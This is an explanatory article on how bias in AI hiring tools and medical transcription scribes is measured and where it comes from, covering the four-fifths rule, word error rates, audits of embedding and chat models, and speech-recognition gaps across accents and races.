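# Hard-to-detect bias in AI hiring tools and medical transcription

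## What the tools do and how a disparity is measured

AI hiring tools score job applicants and recommend some of them to employers. AI scribes record medical visits, transcribe the conversation and draft the clinical note. Both can serve one group slightly worse than another, for example by recommending fewer of its members or losing more of what they tell the doctor. A disparity is any measured difference of this kind between groups, whatever its cause. Disparities in these tools are hard to detect mainly because they appear only when many decisions are compared.

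Suppose a woman applies for a job at a bank and is rejected two days later. A hiring tool gave her a score below the cutoff, and no recruiter opened her file. The tool may mark down people like her, or it may have rejected anyone who gave the same answers. Neither the rejection nor her score would show which happened, because nobody computed the score she would have received as a member of another group.

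Suppose a man tells his doctor that his chest tightens on the stairs, and the signed note does not mention it. Unlike the applicant, he may notice the error if he reads the note. His doctor may well miss it, because, as Kuhn (2026) points out in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a draft that leaves out a detail may give no sign that anything is missing. But AI scribes omit details from all sorts of visits, and a cough at the wrong moment could have caused this omission. Bias would mean that the tool omits such details more often for his group than for others, which a single visit cannot show.

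### From application to recruiter

The most complete public record of a hiring tool in use comes from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants through online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the vendor's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022.

An applicant to one of these positions first plays 12 or 16 short games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A machine-learning model then turns the record of play into a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics trains the model on gameplay from at least 50 people who already do the job, as positive examples, and random profiles from its database, as negative examples. The score therefore measures how much an applicant resembles the employer's current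 staff, which is not quite the same as how well the applicant would do the work. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as positive examples.

Next comes the threshold. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend", so that applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 land on opposite sides although the model barely distinguishes them. On average the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. (Some employers prefer to see three colour bands or five tiers.)

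Finally, a human recruiter decides whom to interview. Each position receives an average of 2,404 applications, too many for a recruiter to read, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is a sensible assumption, but they did not observe the employers' final decisions.

A résumé screener uses text and pymetrics uses gameplay, but the order of steps is much the same: application, score, threshold, recommendation, recruiter. The researchers caution that their findings on games may not apply to résumés.

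### From conversation to signed note

A scribe involves more steps. In Kuhn's account, a microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop records the visit, and the device measures the signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Speech-recognition software converts those numbers into a transcript. Often several word sequences would fit the same sounds, and the software chooses one that both the audio and the patterns in its training data support. Further processing labels each stretch of speech as coming from the clinician, the patient or someone else in the room. When this step fails, the transcript can attribute a doctor's question to the patient as a statement, even if every word is correct.

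A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, then drafts the note from the transcript and instructions about format. The clinician reviews and edits the draft, then takes responsibility for it by signing it.

Each stage receives only the output of the stage before it. The language model has no access to the audio, so a word that the speech recogniser dropped is lost unless the clinician remembers it. Only the clinician has independent knowledge of the visit, and the draft they review reads smoothly whether or not it is right.

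### How widely employers and doctors use them

The usual estimate is that about nine in ten US employers screen applicants with such software. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), in which the university's institute for human-centred AI summarises the pymetrics study, gives this figure. It is probably older than the summary, since the study itself gives "over 90%" and cites a 2021 report. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026), from the trade press, gives a more recent figure that is similar, but "use AI to hire" could cover drafting a job advert as well as rejecting an applicant. *Nearly half of S'pore employers who use AI in HR do so for recruitment* (Salim, 2026) counts only Singapore employers that already use AI in human resources, so the share among all employers there would be lower.

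No 2026 survey cleanly separates AI scribes from other AI tools. The closest categories are in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which went to US physicians in January and February. In that survey, 28% said they use AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 30% said they use it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20%. Some of those doctors are probably typing into a chatbot rather than recording visits. British uptake was lower in August 2025, when 14% of 1,003 general practitioners in the survey *Ambient AI in primary care* reported using an AI scribe and another 39% intended to start soon. Percentages of doctors also understate the volume of notes. *Beyond human ears* reports that more than 7,000 physicians at one large health system used scribes in over 2.5 million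 visits within 14 months.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The basic measure in hiring is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants that the tool recommends. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), an impact ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny.

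If a tool recommends 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 44 of 100 from group B, the selection rates are 60% and 44%. The impact ratio for group B is 0.44 / 0.60, or about 0.73, which is under 0.8.

A low ratio can arise by luck, so the rule has a companion test of statistical significance. Bommasani and colleagues use the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap in selection rates by the amount that such gaps would typically vary if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. Write $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the two selection rates, with A the most-selected group, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the numbers of applicants. Then

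$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{s_A n_A + s_B n_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is simply the selection rate of both groups taken together. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, only about 5% of the time. In the example $\hat{p}$ is 164/300, or 0.547, the denominator comes to 0.061, and z is 0.16 / 0.061, or 2.62. The disparity meets both conditions, and so it counts as adverse impact in the sense of the US guidelines.

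The two conditions can come apart in either direction:

| Applicants (A, B) | Recommended (A, B) | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100 | 120, 44 | 0.73 | 2.62 |
| 50, 25 | 30, 11 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 10,000, 10,000 | 6,000, 5,700 | 0.95 | 4.31 |

The second row has the same selection rates as the first but a quarter of the applicants, so the gap can no longer be distinguished from chance. In the third row, chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, yet the ratio is well above 0.8. A tool could produce a gap like that for years without triggering the rule, and group B would receive 300 fewer recommendations for every 10,000 applications.

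The ratio also depends on whether one counts recommendations or rejections. If a tool recommends 95% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is about 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold, but the second group is rejected twice as often as the first. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) points out that swapping "yes" for "no" in the formula gives a different measure.

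### Word error rate

For transcripts the standard measure is the word error rate. It adds up the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a patient says "I have not had chest pain since the new tablets" and the software writes "I have had chest pain since the new tablet." The software has deleted "not", which reverses the patient's meaning, and substituted "tablet" for "tablets". That is two errors in ten spoken words, so the word error rate is 20%. The transcript "I have not had a chest pain since new tablets" is clumsy but keeps the meaning, and its word error rate is also 20%, from one insertion and one deletion.

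To compare groups, an auditor computes the rate separately for each group's speech. This needs a reference transcript, so somebody must listen to the recordings and type out what people said, which is much of the work that clinics buy a scribe to avoid. The rate also measures only errors in the transcript. If the software transcribes every word about the tight chest correctly and the language model then leaves it out of the note, the word error rate doesn't count the omission.

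### Different treatment and unequal effect

US discrimination law distinguishes two ideas that are both called "bias" in everyday speech. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex, as an employer would if it told its vendor to subtract points from women's scores. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but falls harder on one group. This idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required high-school diplomas and intelligence-test scores. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues recount in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) that both requirements were largely correlated with race, and that the Court ruled against the company even though it had not explicitly used race in its decisions.

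In the clinic, the neutral rule is to use the same speech recogniser for everyone. Allison Koenecke, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, told Axios in *AI can't hear everyone equally* that a biased model still leads to different outcomes for different people, even though sharing one model seems fair at face value.

The distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact fits trained models a little awkwardly. If a résumé screener lowers an applicant's score because of a first name, it is responding to a sign of group membership, which resembles disparate treatment. But nobody at the vendor or the employer need have intended this or even known about it. Feldman and colleagues argue that if the effect is the same, it makes no functional difference to the people affected whether an algorithm uses the trait itself or a proxy, meaning an input that carries information about the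 trait without naming it.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, though computer scientists have often treated it as the legal definition of disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues turned it into a formula for data sets, while acknowledging that the Supreme Court has resisted any "rigid mathematical formula" and that their version ignores statistical significance. Watkins and colleagues object that the formula leaves out most of the law. They argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Regulators with limited resources use the rule as an out-of-court filter, while judges give more weight to significance tests, so the third row of the table above would interest a judge more than someone applying the rule of thumb. The formula also divides by the majority group's selection rate, whereas the original rule divides by the highest rate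 of any group.

A ratio also leaves much of the legal question open. Someone must choose the comparison population, which for firefighters serving Brooklyn could be Brooklyn or all of New York City. An employer that loses the statistical argument can still defend the practice as a business necessity. The rule of thumb itself may lose its official standing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

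### Outcomes and errors

A word error rate measures how much a transcript differs from what the patient said. Comparing selection rates shows whether a hiring tool selects one group more often than another, but not which applicants deserved to be selected.

If 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B are qualified, a tool that makes no errors recommends exactly those 100 people and has an impact ratio of 0.67. A second tool that recommends 50 people from each group, choosing qualified people first, has an impact ratio of 1.0, but it rejects ten qualified people from group A and recommends ten unqualified people from group B. The impact ratio therefore doesn't show whether a tool makes more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, about one group than the other.

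This example depends on knowing who is qualified, but real hiring data seldom contain a trustworthy record of who could have done the job, especially among people whom nobody hired. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of the models' accuracy, so their study compares outcomes but cannot compare errors. They say that adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation but does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. Their shorter summary for Stanford HAI uses looser language, describing the affected positions as ones where the system "discriminated". Agreement with past hiring would not settle much either, because a tool judged against an employer's present staff can match them perfectly while repeating whatever kept other people from being hired.

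Gaps in error rates are stronger evidence that a tool serves one group worse, since nobody benefits from a wrong transcript, but they don't show the cause. If patients from one group mostly attend clinics with noisy rooms and cheap microphones, their transcripts will contain more errors even if the speech recogniser handles every voice equally well. Those patients are still worse off, but replacing the model would not be the obvious fix.

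## How group differences enter the scores of job applicants

A hiring tool can produce a disparity without receiving anyone's race or sex. The disparity can come from the people the model learned to imitate, from inputs that differ between groups, or from the cutoff that turns a score into a recommendation. In tools that read résumés with a language model, it can also come from how developers trained the model on general text and then adjusted its behaviour, before any employer used it.

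### Models trained on an employer's own staff

Pymetrics' models use only gameplay data and learn whatever separates an employer's current staff from random profiles. The employer hired the employees who serve as positive examples, kept them and chose them for this purpose, but they are not necessarily the best at the job. If any of those decisions favoured one group, the model learns to reproduce the result. Researchers call this label bias, because the error is in the labels that mark some examples as good.

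The bias reaches applicants through proxies. Suppose 80% of the chosen employees are men, compared with half of the random profiles. Suppose also that 60% of men and 40% of women play a certain game quickly, and that speed makes no difference to the job. Then 56% of the employees play quickly (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), compared with 50% of the random profiles. The model will give quick players higher scores, although it has no data on anyone's sex and the employer did not choose employees for their speed. Men will score higher on average, but because women who play quickly gain and men who play slowly lose, no single score looks suspicious.

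Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities in pymetrics' recommendations, even though the games contain no overt demographic information. Proxies would explain this, but a disparity in outcomes cannot show which feature of the gameplay is responsible. Pymetrics stores the gameplay and uses it again if the same person applies for another of its positions within 330 days, so the same feature can affect later applications too.

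Pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model it builds. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven of the models and found that the training procedure did constrain them to avoid adverse impact. The constraint can only use data available during training, and the people who later apply for a job may play differently. Critics also doubt that gameplay predicts success at work, which Bommasani and colleagues raise but do not test. If it doesn't, the disparity in scores disadvantages some applicants without helping the employer choose better workers.

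With the same model and applicants, the impact ratio also depends on the cutoff. Suppose the scores of groups A and B follow the same bell curve, except that B's average is lower by a tenth of a standard deviation. This difference would be hard to notice in a list of scores. If the cutoff recommends half of group A, it recommends 46% of group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.92. If it recommends only the top 10% of group A, about 8.4% of group B pass, and the ratio drops to 0.84. At the top 2% it is 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold. Pymetrics' cutoff of 0.5 recommends more than half of applicants on average, so a small difference between groups lowers the ratio fairly little.

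Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, which became public in 2018, is the best-known case of label bias. The model learned from historical data and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", according to Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*. It also discriminated against graduates of women's colleges, according to Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Deleting the word "women's" would still have left the names of those colleges. Wilson and Caliskan argue that nobody can remove every such clue from a résumé, since locations and even word choice carry information about identity, and some clues are also achievements that an employer would want to read about.

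### Language models that rank résumés by similarity

A language model can screen résumés without learning from the employer's staff at all. In one common design, an embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related content get vectors that point in similar directions. The tool then ranks résumés by the cosine similarity between the vector of the job description, $q$, and that of the résumé, $r$:

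$$\cos(q, r) = \frac{q \cdot r}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when both vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Every word in the résumé, including the applicant's name, can shift the résumé's vector a little.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models of this kind. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including chief executives, accountants and secondary school teachers, and put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American. The first name suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest similarity and checked whether each group's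 names appeared equally often. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for race and 27 for gender.

White names came out ahead in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names came out ahead in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's names in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. Black men's names did worst. They never came out ahead of White men's names, and they came out ahead of Black women's names in only 14.8% of tests.

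These figures give the share of tests in which one group had a significant lead, not the size of that lead. A modest gap that recurs in nearly every occupation could put white names ahead in 85% of tests.

Two further results from Wilson and Caliskan complicate the race finding. They had picked White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large body of text as the Black names, to mirror the US population. When they matched names by frequency in a different way, the favoured race could change in most of the tests, so the models may have been responding partly to how common a name is. That would still disadvantage applicants with rare names, but it would be a different problem with a different fix. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger share of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

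### Chat models and post-training

With a chat model, the employer or its vendor writes a prompt containing the job description and a résumé, and the model replies with a score, a yes or no, or a choice between candidates. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and norms.

*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) describes an early large experiment in which five chat models from 2023 and 2024 scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications from 0 to 100. All five models gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. The researchers estimate that with a cutoff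 of 80, which about 35% of applicants would pass, these tiny differences raise Black women's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked which stage of training produces such preferences. They tested 20 post-trained models and nine base models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public labour-market data and made eight versions of every résumé, one for each combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. Each résumé stated these traits in a demographic section near the top. A model read two résumés from different candidates, in random order, and replied "1" or "2" to select one. Each model made 70,800 choices.

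Because the two candidates also differed in qualifications, Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects:

$$\ln \frac{s}{1-s} = \beta_1 G_1 + \beta_2 G_2 + \beta_3 G_3 + \sum_k w_k Q_k + c\,O$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the model selects candidate A over candidate B. Each of the three groups (women, Black candidates and disabled candidates) has its own $G$, which is 1 if only A belongs to the group, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The $Q_k$ are the differences between A and B in education, experience, grades and skills, and $O$ accounts for the order of the résumés. The three $\beta$s are the numbers of interest, the weights that the model gives to group membership when everything else is equal.

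For the post-trained models, $\beta$ was 0.119 for women, 0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. Since $e^{0.119}$ is about 1.13, the models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. They selected Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Given a man and a woman with the same qualifications, the models would choose the woman about 53 times out of 100. Wang and colleagues equate the advantage for women with about one more year of education, but the models gave education rather little weight. By the same coefficients, the advantage is worth less than three months of work experience.

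Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some models favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them, so the average penalty of 6% does not describe any particular product. Among candidates with no work experience, disabled candidates were at a disadvantage of about 11%, compared with about 7% among those with experience.

The models' pattern is very different from that of human employers. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark, employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer, and women 4% more. The comparison is rough, because those experiments counted employers' replies to fictitious applications, while the models had to choose between two candidates.

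### What post-training adds

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of post-training by comparing each of ten post-trained models with its base model. The weight on being female grew by 396%, the weight on being Black by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. They conclude that post-training amplifies the role of demographics in hiring.

This is true, but their own coefficients show that it amplified nearly everything else as well. The base models had chosen almost at random. After post-training, the weights on qualifications were 235% to 352% higher. Dividing each weight by the weight on a year of education shows how much the balance changed:

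| | Weight, base models | Weight, post-trained models | In years of education, base | In years of education, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| One year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Relative to the effect of education, the advantages for female and Black applicants barely changed, and the penalty for disability shrank. Post-training may have taught the models new preferences about groups, or taught them to act on the contents of a résumé, including through preferences they already had. The distinction hardly matters to applicants, since the absolute effect on their chances grew either way, but developers would need a different remedy for a bias that was already present than for one that post-training introduced.

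Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, also compared ten base models with their post-trained versions, but signalled race and gender by name and age by graduation date. Qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training, while the share explained by demographics hardly changed, from 1.5% to 1.6%. Post-training did move choices towards Black and female candidates by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, but the race shift was close to zero without two models that had penalised Black names before post-training and stopped doing so afterwards.

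Post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points. The models' decisions were similar, so an older applicant could not easily avoid this by applying elsewhere. At least nine of the ten post-trained models tended to reject the same older candidate in 20.1% of cases, compared with 14.5% for younger candidates. Post-training therefore does not always favour historically disadvantaged groups, although the results for race and gender alone would suggest that it does.

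To investigate why disability fared worse than race and gender, Wang and colleagues examined the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their sample whose training data are fully public. They used a language model, which they checked against human annotators, to sort 110,295 post-training examples about safety by topic. About 4.6% of the examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples that supported a group's equal standing, where disability had 34% fewer examples than gender and 40% fewer than race.

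They also measured, at each layer, how far changing one candidate's label, for instance from non-disabled to disabled, pushed the model's internal state towards selecting that candidate. They then compared the base and post-trained versions. In the last layer of the larger Olmo-3 model, post-training shifted the effect of the label by +0.267 for gender, +0.440 for race and −0.083 for disability. Disability also had the lowest shift, averaged over layers, in the two other model pairs they examined this way.

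Both findings fit the idea that developers gave their models fewer post-training examples about disability, but neither establishes it. The internal measurements mostly confirm that the model treats the labels differently, which its choices had already shown, and the data come from one family of models. Repeating the post-training with more examples about disability would test the idea directly by showing whether the penalty goes away.

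### Audits that point in different directions

The evidence on race and gender looks contradictory. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models mostly favoured White and male names, whereas Wang and colleagues' chat models favoured Black and female candidates. More recent audits found almost no difference.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen chat models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and answered only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for White names. Of the thirteen later models, seven significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.6 and 3.0 points. Two others favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, which was not significant after correcting for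 testing fourteen models, and four showed no significant gap. Gender followed the same pattern in the thirteen models with results. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women, most by less than a point but Claude 3 Haiku by 5.80.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They varied only the names and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped at least as much as belonging to any group. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can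 AI Judge You?*, likewise found little or no bias in four models by race, ethnicity or Indian surnames associated with caste.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the gap was absent only because the models recognised these tests. When the candidates in a ranking were identical apart from their names, the models usually described the request as a fairness test if asked about its purpose. When the researchers hid the comparison among résumés of varying quality, the models gave that description unprompted only 2% of the time, and there was still no detectable gap.

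However, all of these prompts lacked the context an employer might plausibly include. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) also found almost no bias with similar prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then added details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all the settings tested, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. The gaps persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

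Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, and telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when changing the name on a résumé reversed the decision. Even on anonymised résumés, applicants had a better chance if they belonged to an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, than if they belonged to one from Georgetown or Emory. This gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal representation of race, so the colleges' prestige probably doesn't fully explain it.

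Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring software vendor Eightfold, used real applications instead of altered résumés to compare nine chat models with Eightfold's own product. They removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 applications and calculated selection rates by self-reported race. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was between 0.64 and 0.81 for the chat models and 0.957 for Eightfold's product.

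These numbers are more consistent with the name tests than they seem. For GPT-4o, the low ratio of 0.774 compares Native American with Asian applicants, while the selection rates for Black and White applicants were close, at 65.9% and 68.5%. Applicants from different groups may also have had different qualifications, which a name test holds constant. The vendor's favourable score comes from a study in which Anzenberg and colleagues chose the data, the prompt and the competitors. They drew the applications from Eightfold's own audit data, so some recruiters may have seen the product's score before deciding whom to interview. The study used those decisions to measure accuracy.

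| Study | Type of system | Sign of group membership | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | First name | Rank by similarity | White and male names mostly ahead |
| VoxDev | 5 chat models, 2023–24 | Name | Score from 0 to 100 | Women higher, Black men mostly lower |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chat models up to 2025 | Name or college | Yes or no, with company details | Black and female candidates ahead by up to 12 points |
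| Anzenberg and colleagues (vendor) | 9 chat models | None, names removed | Score, cut at the median | Race impact ratios of 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 post-trained models | Trait stated outright | Choose one of two | Female and Black candidates ahead, disabled candidates behind |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 chat models, 2023–26 | Name | Yes or no, bare prompt | Oldest pro-White and pro-male, later ones reversed or neutral |
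| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 chat models, 2026 | Name | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No reliable gap |

### Which differences between the studies matter

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to model generation. They suggest that changes in post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back towards it. This is plausible for the newest models, several of which show no gap. But their account of the earlier models rests on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023 in the panel, and the VoxDev experiment found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women higher than men. Since two name tests of nominally the same model found gender bias in opposite directions, model generation cannot be the whole explanation. The tests used different résumés and asked different questions. The VoxDev experiment asked for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and the model answered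 yes 91% of the time.

The type of system probably explains some of the difference between Wilson and Caliskan's results and those of the other studies. Developers tuned the embedding models they tested mainly to find related documents, and much less to follow fairness norms, so associations from ordinary text might persist in them more easily. But the base models in Wang and colleagues' study had not gone through post-training either, and they had a very slight bias towards Black candidates. The frequency of the names could be part of the explanation.

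How a résumé signals the applicant's group also seems to matter. A stated trait is unambiguous, whereas a model may or may not associate a given name with a race, and names also suggest social class. This could be why Wang and colleagues found a consistent Black advantage, while Bone and colleagues, who used names, found a shift that depended on two models. Real résumés in the US rarely state the applicant's race, so the name tests are closer to practice in that respect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also included résumés with no name, and found that some models scored every named group lower than the nameless version while others scored named résumés higher. If a name lowers all groups' scores equally, a test that only compares Black with White names will correctly report no bias but miss this odd and possibly unfair behaviour.

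The evidence for the effect of context is stronger than for the other explanations, because Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt while keeping the models and résumés the same. The other explanations mostly rely on comparing studies that differ in several ways. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result does not contradict Karvonen and Marks's findings, since it comes from minimal prompts. But the models that Karvonen and Marks tested are well over a year old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to a paragraph about company culture. Until someone repeats the experiment on newer models, an employer cannot safely assume that a model with a clean published audit will behave the same way under the employer's own prompt.

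## Why speech recognition mishears some patients more than others

Speech recognisers make more errors on some accents, dialects and speech disorders than on others, probably mainly because their training data contain few examples of the ones they mishear most. A vendor can't remove a patient's accent from a recording the way it can delete an applicant's name from a résumé, because the accent is part of the sound that the recogniser has to interpret. Newer recognisers make fewer errors overall, but they have closed only some of the gaps between groups.

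### From sound to likely words

A traditional recogniser has two parts, as Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues explain in *Decoding disparities* (2024). An acoustic model estimates which speech sounds the audio contains, and a language model estimates which sequences of words people are likely to say. The recogniser outputs the word sequence that does best on both counts together:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W} \; P(A \mid W)\, P(W)$$

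Here $A$ is the audio and $W$ is a candidate sequence of words. The first factor is the probability of this audio if the speaker said $W$, and the second is the probability that anyone would say $W$. Newer recognisers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, also use both the sound and how probable the words are, but they combine them in a single neural network, with no separate factors to inspect.

In some American dialects, including many varieties of African American English, "pin" and "pen" sound the same. Suppose a patient who speaks this way says "I lost my pen", meaning an insulin pen, with a vowel closer to the one most speakers in the training data use for "pin". The sound might then be six times as probable if the word were "pin" as if it were "pen". If the patient has just mentioned insulin, the language model might assign "pen" fifty times the probability of "pin". Together, these favour "pen"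 by about eight to one, so the recogniser gets the word right. Without that context, the language model might assign the two words equal probability, and the recogniser would write "pin" because it better matches the sound.

A dropped consonant can reverse the meaning of a sentence in the transcript. Many speakers leave off the last sound of a word that ends in two consonants, and Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, found recognisers writing "tess" for "test" and "neck" for "next". If a patient says "I can't feel my toes" without the final t in "can't", the recogniser may write "I can feel my toes". The language model can do little to correct this error, because both sentences are plausible in a clinic.

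Short answers give speech recognisers the least context. Zolnoori and colleagues tested recognisers on recordings of home-care visits, and the most accurate one had an average word error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, compared with 37% on those of more than eleven. Much of this was because the software often attributed correctly recognised words to the wrong speaker in quick exchanges, rather than because it lacked context. Sounds such as "mm-hm", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question about allergies, are even harder to recognise. A systematic review, *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation*, describes a test in which recognisers from Google and Amazon had overall word error rates of about 12% but got 94.7% and 98.7% of the clinically relevant sounds of this kind wrong.

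### Voices that are rare in the training data

A speech recognition model learns how words sound from transcribed recordings. If nearly all the recorded speakers pronounce "pen" one way, the model learns that pronunciation well and treats a different pronunciation as evidence for another word.

Developers also have little incentive to notice the disparity. Suppose 95% of the speech in a test set comes from speakers with a mainstream accent, with a word error rate of 6%, and 5% comes from speakers with a minority accent, with a rate of 30%. Lowering the mainstream rate to 5% lowers the overall rate by 0.95 percentage points. Halving the minority rate lowers it by only 0.75 points, although it would make far more difference to the people affected. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the technical reports for 16 prominent recognisers and found that only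 12 of their 61 evaluations took any account of accents.

The transcripts in the training data can also be wrong. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* and point out that annotators who don't know the dialect may mislabel it. Zolnoori and colleagues found that outside transcription services had a word error rate of 14% on their recordings, so they had their own staff type the reference transcripts.

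Retraining tests more directly whether missing data cause the errors. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of tutors and found that recognition was worse for Black tutors than for White tutors. Further training on Black speech reduced the gap but did not eliminate it, which suggests that scarce data explain a large part of the gap but perhaps not all of it. Black tutors' teaching scored higher in human transcripts, but the errors in the automatic transcripts hid this advantage.

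Disordered speech is harder to transcribe because two people with the same diagnosis may speak quite differently. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025), a study of speech after a stroke, found that Whisper could not transcribe single words from an unfamiliar set of clinical recordings without being adapted to those speakers.

### Race and recording quality

In the best-known measurement of a racial gap, from 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran recordings of 73 Black and 42 White speakers through five commercial speech recognisers. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the White speakers. The gap was equally large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. All five systems are now several generations old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest.

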